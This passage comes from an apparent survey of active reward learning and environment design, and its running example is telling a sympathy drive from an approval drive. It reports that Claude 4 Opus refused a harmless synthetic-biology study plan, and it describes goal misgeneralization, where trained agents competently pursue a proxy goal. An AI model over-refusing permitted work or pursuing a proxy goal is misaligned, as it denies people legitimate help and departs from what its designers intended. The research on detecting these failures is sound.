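Choosing environments by regret can also waste trials. If a hypothesis has a probability of 1% and the compromise policy would lose 1,000 under it, the hypothesis adds 10 to the average regret. The program may therefore test it repeatedly, although finding out whether it is true brings at most 0.08 bits. That may be sensible when building a machine that must not fail badly, but it is a slow way to identify a drive. Once regret is zero everywhere, it also gives no basis for choosing another trial, even if several different reward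 functions still fit. The program has then established only that the average reward produces optimal behaviour in every available environment.

Bajgar and colleagues tested information gain on small grids. In one, the program had to learn how much an expert disliked water, mud and lava. The grid also had a "jail" square that the expert could never leave. An earlier method, which looked for trajectories with unpredictable actions, chose only demonstrations that began in jail, where the expert acted randomly and so revealed nothing about the reward. Information gain did not favour the jail, because all the reward functions predicted the same random behaviour there. It left less uncertainty than every rival method in that grid and in another with random rewards. These experiments varied only where the expert started. The same formula can also compare environments with different dynamics, but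 Bajgar and colleagues did not test this.

They also compared whole trajectories with answers about single states. The program learned more from one trajectory than from one answer, but it learned even faster when it received as many separate answers as a trajectory has steps, because it could choose every state. Separate answers are impractical in a task like driving, where people find it easier to drive for a while than to label hundreds of unrelated moments. They are also impractical for an animal in an arena.

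### Choosing an environment and a comparison

CRED (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*) learns a person's reward from comparisons between trajectories, and it also chooses the environment for those comparisons. It starts with a list of features, such as the length of a route or the distance it covers on grass. It models the reward as a weighted sum of these features, so it has to learn only the weights.

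For a given environment, CRED draws many sets of weights from its belief and keeps a few that differ strongly from one another. It finds the best trajectory under each set and calculates the expected information gain from asking a person to compare each pair of trajectories. The environment's score is the highest gain from any pair. An outer search looks for the environment with the highest score. Since scoring is slow, the search fits a statistical model to the environments it has already scored and uses it to choose which one to try next.

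Applied to the helper, CRED would sample a sympathy drive and an approval drive and find the best trajectory for each. In the original room, the best trajectory for both is to open the door at once, so comparing them would reveal nothing. In the second room, which has the concealed lever, the sympathetic helper's best trajectory is to pull the lever and the approval-driven helper's is to rest. Comparing these trajectories would be informative, which favors choosing the second room.

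The 2025 experiments used ten simulated users with different weights. CRED learned from one map of varied terrain and then planned routes on three others. Its reward estimates converged within 15 questions, while the next best method needed about 25 and did not always converge. On the new maps, routes based on CRED's estimates lost an average of 0.7% of the achievable reward, compared with 4.4% for the best alternative. CRED also did better on a street map, but by a much smaller margin.

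*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to landing a spacecraft in varying wind, carrying coffee across a cluttered table and delivering food through streets with different surfaces. The final correlations between the estimated and true rewards were 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906, respectively. Removing either the choice of environment or the sampling of different weights made learning slower or less accurate in all three tasks. Choosing environments at random was usually worse too. The exception was random trajectories in random environments, which were competitive in the delivery task, partly because they did not have to reach the destination and so covered a wider range of features.

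The same researchers then asked 25 people to answer six questions per task under each of three methods. The table shows the median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one.

| Method | Carrying coffee | Delivering food |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories based on the current average estimate, in one environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

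The differences were statistically significant, except the one between CRED and the random method in the coffee task. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier and less tiring. However, the researchers had told them to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. The study therefore tested how well people could communicate a preference they had just learned. It did not test whether CRED can discover a preference that someone already has.

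Comparisons are also a doubtful way to measure social drives in people. Someone who wants approval has a reason to pick the trajectory in which they look kind, so their answer may reflect how they expect the experimenter to judge them. Choices in a room with a real penalty avoid some of this problem, because people give up less by talking kindly than by pulling a lever with a penalty of 4.5.

### Curvature as a measure of information

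*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) returns to demonstrations and gives a guarantee that the earlier methods for choosing dynamics lacked. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The expert chooses noisily in the way Cao, Cohen and Szpruch describe, and the program is given the noise level. The aim is to learn a reward function that produces good behaviour in every environment on a fixed list.

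The curvature of an environment's best achievable value measures how much demonstrations there can reveal about the reward weights. This value depends on the weights and includes a bonus for random choices. Its first derivative with respect to a weight is the average amount of the corresponding feature that the expert collects. The second derivative is the rate at which that amount would change with the weight. If the amount would barely change, demonstrations provide little information about the weight, and if it would not change at all, they provide none. The matrix H contains all the second derivatives, so it also covers combinations of weights.

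For a single choice in which the helper helps with probability p, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when the helper helps half the time, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. If a sympathetic helper will give up as much as 9 to help, the experimenter therefore learns most about the strength of its drive when helping requires a sacrifice close to 9. A sacrifice of 4.5 is best for telling sympathy from approval, but a fairly reliable helper nearly always pulls the lever at that level, so the experimenter learns little about how much more it would have given up.

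Some combinations of weights have zero curvature in a given environment, for example those that amount to potential shaping or change the reward only in states the expert cannot reach. The same combination may have positive curvature in a second environment, so changing the dynamics can help.

The program adds up the curvature of every demonstration so far to get a total, H_total. It then scores each environment P by

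g(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H_total v),

where v is any combination of weights that the listed environments can reveal. The score is high when an environment provides a lot of information about a combination on which the program has little.

Suppose the helper has both drives and does not imagine an audience. Its behaviour then depends only on the sum of the two drives in the open room, and only on sympathy in the hidden room. Suppose also that each demonstration provides one unit of information, and that the program has seen ten demonstrations in the open room and one in the hidden room. Another demonstration would score 0.1 in the open room and 1 in the hidden room, so the program should choose the hidden room until it has seen equal numbers of demonstrations in the two rooms.

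The method of choosing matters more when the list of environments contains near-duplicates. If the list has nine versions of the open room and one hidden room, a program that takes each in turn collects only ten of its first 100 demonstrations in the hidden room, while a program that chooses by score collects about 50 there. The program that takes turns would need 500 demonstrations to learn as much about sympathy.

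### A warm-up phase and an active phase

The curvature depends on the expert's true reward, which the program has to estimate. If its early estimate is badly wrong, the program may also misidentify the informative environments. Villin and his co-authors therefore start with a warm-up phase, in which the program cycles through the list of environments. This phase ends when the program has collected enough information about every combination of weights that the list can reveal. Its estimate is then close enough to the true reward that the estimated curvatures are correct to within a constant factor.

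In the active phase, the program calculates every environment's curvature from its current reward estimate, picks the environment with the highest score, observes the expert there and estimates the reward again. It can reuse the policies it found while estimating the reward, so choosing an environment takes much less computation than with Kleine Buening's method.

The guarantee concerns the worst result in any listed environment, measured as the shortfall from the expert's own performance. If the warm-up takes no more than half of the rounds, then with high probability this shortfall is at most proportional to

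d\* × d_U / (n × m),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of rounds and m the number of demonstrations per round, d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the list can reveal, and d\* measures how noisy the demonstrations are compared with the information they carry. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The number of environments does not appear in it, although a longer list does lengthen the warm-up. When rebuilding the environment is expensive, the program can take several demonstrations at once without weakening the bound, up to a limit that grows with the length of a demonstration.

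When only one environment is informative, the corresponding bound for rotation contains the number of environments instead of d_U. Active selection therefore has a proven advantage over rotation only when the list contains more environments than d_U. The calculated warm-up is very conservative, partly because the information it requires grows with the fourth power of the length of a demonstration. In their experiments, Villin and his co-authors instead gave the warm-up a third of the budget.

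### Random problems and 100 mazes

The first experiments used randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions. Each list contained ten environments, and the program received 100 demonstrations. The choice of environment made no difference when all ten left the same aspects of the reward hidden. When the environments all differed to a similar degree, active selection used them about equally often, much as rotation would. Active selection helped most when some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

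After learning, the program faced 1,000 environments it had never seen. The table gives its largest shortfall among them, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Ten evenly different environments | Ten unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening's regret method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
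| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes from using more than one environment. In the second column, how the program chooses them also matters. In the ten training environments, rotating through the environments ended with about three times the shortfall of selecting them actively from the start. A warm-up lasting a third of the budget raised the shortfall by only about 15%.

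The next test used lists of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares. The expert was rewarded for waiting in any of three goal squares, whose values were random. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to match the performance that rotation reached with 100. It had used at most a fifth of the mazes by then, while rotation had used them all. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

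The guarantee does not cover the program that achieved the fivefold saving, because that program had no warm-up. The theory probably does not explain the saving either. The reward had 245 weights, one for each square-action pair, and the list had only 100 mazes, so d_U was probably larger than the number of environments. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may perform well from the start because it naturally starts with combinations of weights it has not yet covered.

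Feedback from the expert was important in the mazes, where a version that planned all its environments in advance, by calculating curvatures for a reward of zero everywhere, did worse than rotation. The same version was competitive on the random problems. An experimenter who cannot rebuild the arena between sessions should therefore simulate a fixed plan before relying on it.

### Why unsolvable mazes were informative

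About a third of the 100 mazes had no open path to any goal, yet active selection often chose them. In a solvable maze, the expert soon reaches a goal and waits there, so its behavior reveals little about how it values the other squares. If the goals are out of reach but the rest of the maze is open, the expert wanders at random among the squares it can reach, and the program learns that the expert values all those squares equally.

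Kleine Buening and his co-authors had taken the opposite view two years earlier. They wrote that unsolvable mazes give "no information at all", and counted their regret score's tendency to avoid them as an advantage. Victor Villin co-wrote both papers. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because unsolvable mazes can differ a lot. One that traps the expert in a corner shows almost nothing, while one with plenty of open space shows that the expert has no preference among many squares. Confirming that squares are equal also adds little to the regret score, since a policy loses nothing by choosing among equally good squares at random.

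The room with the dead door is like the unsolvable maze. It cannot separate sympathy from approval, because a helper with either motive rests when the door does not work. But it can reveal a helper that enjoys working the latch. If the program assigns equal probability to the suffering penalty and the latch reward, selecting by regret would also favor this room. The compromise policy works the latch forever, which gives a regret of 20 under the suffering penalty and an average regret of 10. With a working door, the average regret is zero. An experimenter should therefore not remove a room from the list merely because the agent cannot succeed there.

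### Errors that more demonstrations cannot remove

Performance in the listed environments does not ensure performance elsewhere. For an environment outside the list, Villin and his co-authors prove a bound with two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, as before. The other is proportional to

g⊥(P) × B²,

where B is the largest size that the reward weights could have. g⊥(P) is the curvature of the new environment for combinations of weights that no listed environment reveals. The second part does not depend on the number of demonstrations. It is zero only if the listed environments reveal everything that affects the expert's behaviour in the new one.

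Suppose every room on the list has an audience. The helper will give up as much as 12.6 to release its partner, 9 from sympathy and 3.6 from approval. The program learns the total but has no evidence about how it divides. If it splits the total evenly, it will predict that the helper would give up only 6.3 in a hidden room, when the true figure is 9. If the release requires giving up 8, a machine built on this estimate would leave the partner stuck, while the helper would pull the lever. A few demonstrations in a hidden room would correct the error, though even a million more in front of an audience would not.

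The bound is the largest the error could be, and a program might divide the total correctly by luck. An experimenter can use g⊥ to look for gaps in the list before collecting any data. The exact value of g⊥ depends on the unknown reward, but the combinations of weights that an environment can reveal depend only on its dynamics and the chosen features. The experimenter can therefore calculate these combinations for a planned test environment and check whether the list covers them.

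### Small worlds and capable experts

Villin and his co-authors tested environments with no more than 49 states, where a computer can find the optimal policy exactly. The program must find one such policy for every environment, which soon takes a lot of computation if the list is long or the world is complex. Villin and his co-authors propose extending the method by using the last layer of a neural network as the features, but they have not tested this. Kleine Buening's robot experiments and CRED's coffee task show that related methods can run in larger worlds, though without a guarantee.

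Another restriction is that the features must be known. A social feature such as "the partner thinks well of the helper" may be difficult to define, and the algorithm cannot learn the weight of a feature missing from its list, whichever environment it chooses.

The guarantee still holds if the expert's behaviour is optimal for a slightly different reward from the intended one, or is more or less random than the program assumes. The bound then grows by an amount proportional to the expert's own shortfall, which further demonstrations do not reduce. When the assumed randomness is wrong, this extra error grows with the square of the mistake, so a 20% mistake can add four times as much error as a 10% mistake. The extension requires the expert to follow the same slightly different reward in every listed environment, so it does not cover a helper that behaves well in one room but misunderstands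 the lever in another.

All these methods also assume that demonstrations are independent once the reward and the environment are known, and that the expert acts competently as soon as it enters a new environment. Animals violate both assumptions. The rats in the door-opening experiments learned slowly and carried habits from one arrangement to the next. If a program moved a rat to a new arena after every session, it would treat habits from the previous arena as evidence about the rat's reward. An experimenter could use a fresh group of rats for each arena, but each new environment would then require many more animals and days of training, which the program would have to take into account when choosing.

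## How can a program generate environments in which candidate drives disagree?

Most algorithms for active reward learning choose among environments that someone has already built, so they cannot find a revealing one that nobody thought of. In unsupervised environment design, a technique for training capable agents, a program called the generator builds the environments. The designer leaves some features open, such as the positions of walls, and the generator fills them in to produce a level. A second program, the student, learns to act in that level, and the generator learns to produce levels with a high score. With a suitable score, the same method can search for levels in which two candidate drives lead to different behaviour.

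### Regret and the first generators

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the technique and compared three ways of generating levels. Placing blocks at random rarely produces anything like a maze. A generator trained to minimise the student's return soon walls off the goal, so the student learns nothing. The third generator, which the paper proposes, maximises the student's regret. Regret is zero on levels the student has mastered and on impossible levels, where even the best policy fails. It is highest on solvable levels that the student handles badly.

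The best achievable return is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second student to stand in for the best policy. The main student is called the protagonist and the second the antagonist. Both try each level several times, and

regret ≈ antagonist's highest return − protagonist's average return.

The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this gap, while the protagonist learns to close it. As the protagonist masters simple levels, the generator has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues proved that minimising the worst-case regret gives a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and the difference in return between success and failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures.

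The training often goes wrong before it gets that far. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that the generator has to set more than 169 features of a maze before it gets any feedback, and that it often settles on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing task, the protagonist fell so far behind on the early tracks that it never recovered. The antagonist kept beating it on simpler and simpler tracks, so the generator had no incentive to make them complex. After five million steps, the protagonist still could not drive round a simple loop. Mediratta and colleagues got better results by giving the programs a bonus for varied choices and by having the protagonist copy the antagonist.

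Two successors don't use a trained generator. Prioritized Level Replay, from 2021, creates levels at random and keeps the highest-scoring ones for further training. ACCEL, from 2022, also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept, such as moving an object. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes this as exploring the neighbourhood of high-regret levels. Both methods usually estimate regret from the student's own results, for example by subtracting the return the student currently expects on a level from the highest return it has achieved there.

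These estimates can be poor. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the estimates tracked the student's success rate rather than its regret, so students spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. True regret worked well in the simple settings where the researchers could calculate it. They replaced the estimates with p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. This score is highest when the student succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses it.

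Random search also works less well in large environments, where interesting levels may be very rare. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, give the example of a maze with a locked door and a key. In most random layouts, the student can walk round the door and never needs the key. Their generator builds each part of the level just before the student sees it, so it can get feedback on separate parts of the design. Their regret estimate relies on the student's predictions of its own return, which can be too high on an impossible level, so they score any level the student has never solved as zero.

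That precaution makes sense for training, but it would discard the room with the dead door, which can expose a helper that works the latch for its own sake.

### High regret without disagreement

Regret compares an agent with the best policy for one reward function. Two agents that each act perfectly on their own reward have zero regret in every environment, however differently they behave. High regret may also come from something that affects every agent equally.

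Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent cannot see which. It gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly, so it averages 0 whatever it does, while a policy that knew the answer would get 1. The regret is therefore 1, and training cannot reduce it. The set of levels also includes ordinary mazes with a regret of at most 0.9, which training could remove. A generator that maximises regret eventually chooses only the T-shaped mazes, and learning stops. Beukman and colleagues address this by fixing the agent's behaviour on those mazes and then repeating the search among the remaining levels.

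The helper could face a similar puzzle. Suppose two identical latches are in plain view of the partner, only one is connected to the door, and the helper has a single attempt. If a release is worth 1 under either drive, both the sympathetic helper and the approval-driven helper have to guess. They behave identically, and each has a regret of 0.5.

The regret that Kleine Buening and colleagues used to choose demonstrations is a different quantity, because it measures a compromise between candidate rewards.

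### Searching for disagreement directly

An experimenter can instead make the difference in behaviour the score. The first step is to train one agent for each candidate drive, using the same learning algorithm and the same varied collection of environments. The experimenter then stops the training and searches for the level θ that maximises

D(θ) = ½ Σ |p₁(y|θ) − p₂(y|θ)|,

where y is an observable outcome, such as which latch the helper uses, and p₁ and p₂ are the two agents' probabilities of producing it. D is 0 if the agents behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. Expected information gain would also serve as the score.

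The search needs two conditions. For competence, each agent must get at least, say, 90% of the best return its own reward allows in that level. For realism, θ must be a level that an experimenter could build and that the people or animals under study would find reasonably normal.

In an example five-by-five grid, the helper starts in one corner and can walk to either of two latches, one visible to the partner and one concealed. Either latch frees the partner and ends the session. Under the sympathy hypothesis, using either latch earns a reward of 1. Under the approval hypothesis, the visible latch earns 1 and the concealed one earns 0.1, because the helper imagines an audience. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses mazes in which a reward of 1 at a distance of d steps is worth γ^(d−1), and this example discounts rewards the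 same way, with γ = 0.9. The helper makes occasional mistakes, choosing each latch with a probability proportional to exp(value/0.1).

| Steps to visible latch | Steps to concealed latch | Sympathetic helper uses concealed latch | Approval-driven helper uses concealed latch | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.3% | 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 6 | 6 | 50% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | 99.1% | 1.3% | 0.978 |
| 8 | 1 | 99.5% | 2.2% | 0.972 |

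The search would choose the third layout. Moving the visible latch to the far corner makes the sympathetic helper's choice slightly more reliable but makes the approval-driven helper more likely to settle for imagined approval close by. In the chosen layout, each helper's regret under its own reward is below 0.01. A generator that maximised regret would therefore select the room with the two identical latches, where the regret is 0.5 and D is 0.

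The competence condition matters once the generator can add walls. Suppose it builds a winding maze with the visible latch 12 steps away, and only the sympathetic agent has learned to follow long corridors. That agent always frees its partner and the approval-driven agent never does, so D is 1, its maximum. But an approval-driven agent that knew the way would also have used the latch, for a return of 0.9^11, or about 0.31. The actual approval-driven agent gets 0, so it fails the 90% requirement and the search rejects the maze.

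### Separating an intended goal from a proxy

Scoring one agent by the other drive's reward makes regret a closer measure of disagreement. In the best grid layout, the approval-driven helper usually walks seven steps to be seen when it could have freed its partner in one, so its regret under the sympathy reward is 0.46. Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied a version of this idea to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

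In the simplest example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. The intended goal is to go to the cheese, and going to the corner is a proxy that works almost as well in training. A level distinguishes the two goals if some policy that is perfect for the proxy does worse at the intended goal than the best policy for that goal. A maze with reachable cheese far from the corner usually distinguishes them.

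Their first theorem shows why ordinary training can miss the difference. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, a share α of training levels distinguishes the goals, and training finds a policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly. For instance, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of return on average. If, after training, a share β of levels distinguishes the goals by more than C, the same mouse loses more than β × C on average.

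The second theorem concerns a policy whose worst regret on any mix of levels is within ε of the smallest possible. If the agent can see the whole level, the policy's return is within ε of the best possible on every mix, including those it meets after training. This is because such an agent could in principle act perfectly in each level, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero and the policy's regret is at most ε everywhere. If the agent cannot see the whole level, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret it cannot avoid, as in the T-shaped maze.

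The theorem is about behaviour within a fixed set of levels. It does not say that the agent has come to want the cheese, and it assumes an ideal generator. To see how real generators compare, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on 13-by-13 mazes:

- In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner.
- In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish.
- In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Only chests bring a reward, but keys are usually scarce, so collecting as many as possible works nearly as well.

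The experiments tested shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0%. Training on random levels led to the intended behaviour only when the share was about 10% in the corner and key tasks, or 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. ACCEL did best when a separate program calculated the exact best return for every level, and it then worked in all three tasks at every share above zero. The generators had found the rare distinguishing levels and used them far more often than random sampling would have.

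The researchers also checked whether the agents that failed were simply incompetent. Agents that did badly on distinguishing levels still did well there when measured by the proxy goal, which suggests that they were pursuing it competently.

The exceptions show that the search depends on how it estimates regret and how it can change levels. ACCEL did worse than random training in the key task when it used estimated returns instead of exact ones. The estimate used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level, but the agent seldom did well by chance in levels with many keys and few chests. ACCEL therefore underestimated the regret in those levels, which were the ones that mattered. In the main experiments, it could move walls but not the cheese, so it could not create a distinguishing level if the random supply had none. When it could move the cheese, it succeeded even without such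 levels in the supply. In a test of 122 cheese positions within one maze, some agents still reached the cheese in most positions but not all.

This search requires the intended reward but not the proxy, so it can expose a wrong goal that nobody has listed. It would suit a programmer who has chosen to give an agent a sympathy drive and wants to know whether the agent has learned something else. A psychologist studying which drive people have does not know the true reward, so needs the search for disagreement, which requires a list of rivals.

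### Images that split vision models

In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) compared models of human vision by using a search to create images that two neural networks classify differently. If one network classifies an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, a person's answer must count against at least one of them.

The score for such an image is the smallest of four probabilities: that network A detects a 7, that A does not detect a 3, that B detects a 3, and that B does not detect a 7. The score is therefore high only if both networks are confident and disagree. The researchers considered expected information gain the ideal score but found it too hard to calculate for such complex models. Their program started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step to raise the score.

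Thirty people then rated which digits they saw in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. Of nine networks, the one that best predicted their ratings classifies an image by how well it can explain the image as an example of each digit. But many images built to make two conventional classifiers disagree looked like meaningless patterns, and people's ratings contradicted both networks. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did. The network that predicted best overall also did worse than the conventional classifiers on ordinary digits. A ranking based on extreme cases may therefore not hold in normal ones, and the right model may not be among the candidates.

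*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) kept the images closer to normal. It compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. One learned to recognise objects, two learned to identify faces, and two learned to compress and reconstruct images of faces. The sixth learned inverse rendering, which means working out the settings of the graphics program that produced a face.

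The researchers asked 90 people to arrange pairs of computer-generated faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. A third saw random faces, a third saw pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different, and a third saw "controversial" faces, chosen to make the networks disagree. With the random and evenly spaced faces, no network was significantly better than all the others. With the controversial faces, the inverse-rendering network beat the other five, and a second controversial set gave the same result.

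People judged the evenly spaced pairs very consistently, but the set failed to distinguish the six networks because all of them predicted the judgments almost as well as possible. Similarly, an experimenter who varied the helper's effort from trivial to exhausting, always with the partner watching, could get equally consistent data and learn nothing about the motive.

The score in the face study also works for more than two hypotheses. It treats each network in turn as the true one and measures how much better that network predicts the data than its strongest rival does, giving the most weight to cases in which the rival would predict better. With several candidate drives, the average of D over all pairs could be high even if two drives remained indistinguishable. Comparing each drive with its strongest rival makes this less likely.

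To keep the faces realistic, the program could vary each feature by no more than two standard deviations from the average face. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions still favoured the winning network, because it had been trained on the output of the same graphics program that made the test images.

### Value conflicts for language models

A search for disagreement can also use written scenarios. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude, a family of language models, had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write requests in which the two values conflict. The models also rewrote each request so that the user favours one value or the other. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's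 board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, including a varied subset of 300,000.

Twelve leading models of the time responded to the scenarios. An automated process rated each response on both of the scenario's values, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for whichever value divided the models more. A score of 1.5 or more counted as high. Since a standard deviation can be at most half the range, a high score means the highest and lowest ratings were at least three points apart. More than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 did so among most of them.

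Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in the documents that companies write to specify how their models should behave. They asked three language models to judge whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's published specification. A majority of the judges faulted all five responses in 9.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% where disagreement was low. Some of the high-disagreement scenarios exposed contradictions in the specification, such as one between a principle of assuming good intentions and a safety rule. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

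This is strong evidence that automatic search can find many disagreements, but weaker evidence about their causes. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology that Claude 4 Sonnet answered. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a separate safety filter on Opus, but an observer who saw only the two responses could easily have concluded that the models had different values.

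### How the search goes wrong

A program that maximises disagreement will use any source of it. The meaningless digit images came from a search with no limits on realism. A similar search for the helper might produce a room with 40 latches and a partner who faces the wall, where the trained agents disagree because neither was trained on anything like it. An experimenter can reduce this problem by starting from an ordinary room, allowing only a few changes, and keeping the result only if the agents still disagree when small details vary.

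Incompetence is harder to exclude, because the best achievable return is often as difficult to calculate here as it is for regret. In PAIRED's racing experiment, the protagonist and the antagonist received the same reward for driving and learned by the same algorithm on the same tracks, yet one drove well and the other could not finish a simple loop. If the two agents had had different drives, that difference in performance would have looked like the effect of the drives.

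For each promising room, the experimenter can add a matching room of equal difficulty in which both drives favour the same action. An agent that fails there is probably confused. Since separate training runs vary, the experimenter can also train several agents for each drive and require behaviour to differ more between drives than between runs of the same drive.

Search also tends to select lucky results. Suppose two agents behave identically, each helping half the time in every room, and a program tests each agent ten times in each of 1,000 rooms. In any one room, their helping rates have only about a 0.26% chance of differing by 70 percentage points or more. But there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 1,000 rooms will show such a difference, and the program would report that room as its best discovery.

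The solution is to test the selected rooms again and use only the new results. Rutherford and colleagues did this when measuring how agents perform on their worst levels. They ran each agent ten times on each of 10,000 levels, picked the levels where it did worst, and ran it again on those levels before reporting a success rate.

Repeated tests cannot reveal levels that the generator never produces. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios underrepresent serious biological and chemical risks because the models generating them often refused to write about these risks. The researchers used three models partly because each tended towards its own topics and style, but all three had safety training. In the helper example, if a generator could move walls and latches but not conceal a latch, sympathy and approval would agree in every room it could produce.

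## What changes when the candidate drives are tested in agents that learn?

A reward function and an environment are enough to predict what a perfect planner will do. A learning agent's behaviour also depends on its learning algorithm, its training history and its random seed, the number that determines every chance event in a training run. A test of a candidate drive therefore needs a training environment, where the reward shapes the agent, and a separate test environment, where the experimenter finds out what the agent has learned.

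### The same reward can teach different goals

In the video game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin for the test, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level. Agents did this less often if the coin had been placed randomly in more of their training levels.

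A helper could go wrong in the same way. If its partner can see it on every training day, a helper with an approval drive learns to open the door whenever somebody is stuck. It may keep doing so in a hidden room, where the drive gives it little reason to. An experimenter who saw only the test would wrongly call it sympathetic. Including some hidden rooms in training makes this mistake less likely.

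Chance alone can also change what an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed. They then offered each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a green line. Most agents still navigated competently, but many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. This is probably because the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the line in the green channel would go for the green line, while one that used the red channel would go for the gem. In a later batch of 512 agents, only one highly competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

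The order of training can matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek one object, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them to seek a second. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Agents still valued features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, agents learned to value the second object's other feature less, and reversing the order could significantly change their final preferences. But order explained only a small part of the variation, because a predictive model that left out order did almost as well as the full model. Brown and Young also trained only one agent per sequence, so a difference between any two sequences could be due to the random seed.

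The rats in the door-opening experiments showed a similar effect of order. A simulated helper that lives first with watchful partners and later with inattentive ones may therefore end up different from one that meets them in the opposite order, even if both have the same drive throughout.

### One trained agent is one observation

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) compares a trained agent to an individual rat, and a learning algorithm, with all its settings fixed, to a subspecies. Testing one agent is not enough to describe its algorithm, just as watching one rat run a maze is not enough to describe its subspecies. Agents from the same algorithm differ because they start with different random weights and then have different experiences.

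In this comparison, a drive is a property of the subspecies, so many trials of one agent are not independent evidence about it. Treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets sent during one run of a network, which are one experimental unit observed a million times. It recommends summarising each run by a single number and calculating the statistics from those numbers.

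Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the audience lowers helping by an average of 40 percentage points in agents with an approval drive, and by an average of zero in agents with a sympathy drive. Luck in training spreads the individual agents around both averages with a standard deviation of 20 points. The analyst concludes that the drive is approval if the observed drop is more than 20 points. If helping rates are near one half, the analyst is right about this often:

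| Test | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|
| One agent, 10 trials in each room | 75% |
| One agent, 1,000 trials in each room | 84% |
| Ten agents, 10 trials each in each room | 98% |

The second test uses ten times as many trials as the third and is wrong about nine times as often. More trials would not help, because they would only measure one agent's quirks more precisely.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these sources of variation in 60 training runs on a small grid task. About ten pairs of agents, each pair sharing a seed, were enough to detect a difference of 10 points in success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred pairs, because chance in the test episodes accounted for 76% of the verdict's variation. An experimenter should therefore record how often each agent helps instead of labelling it a helper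 or a non-helper.

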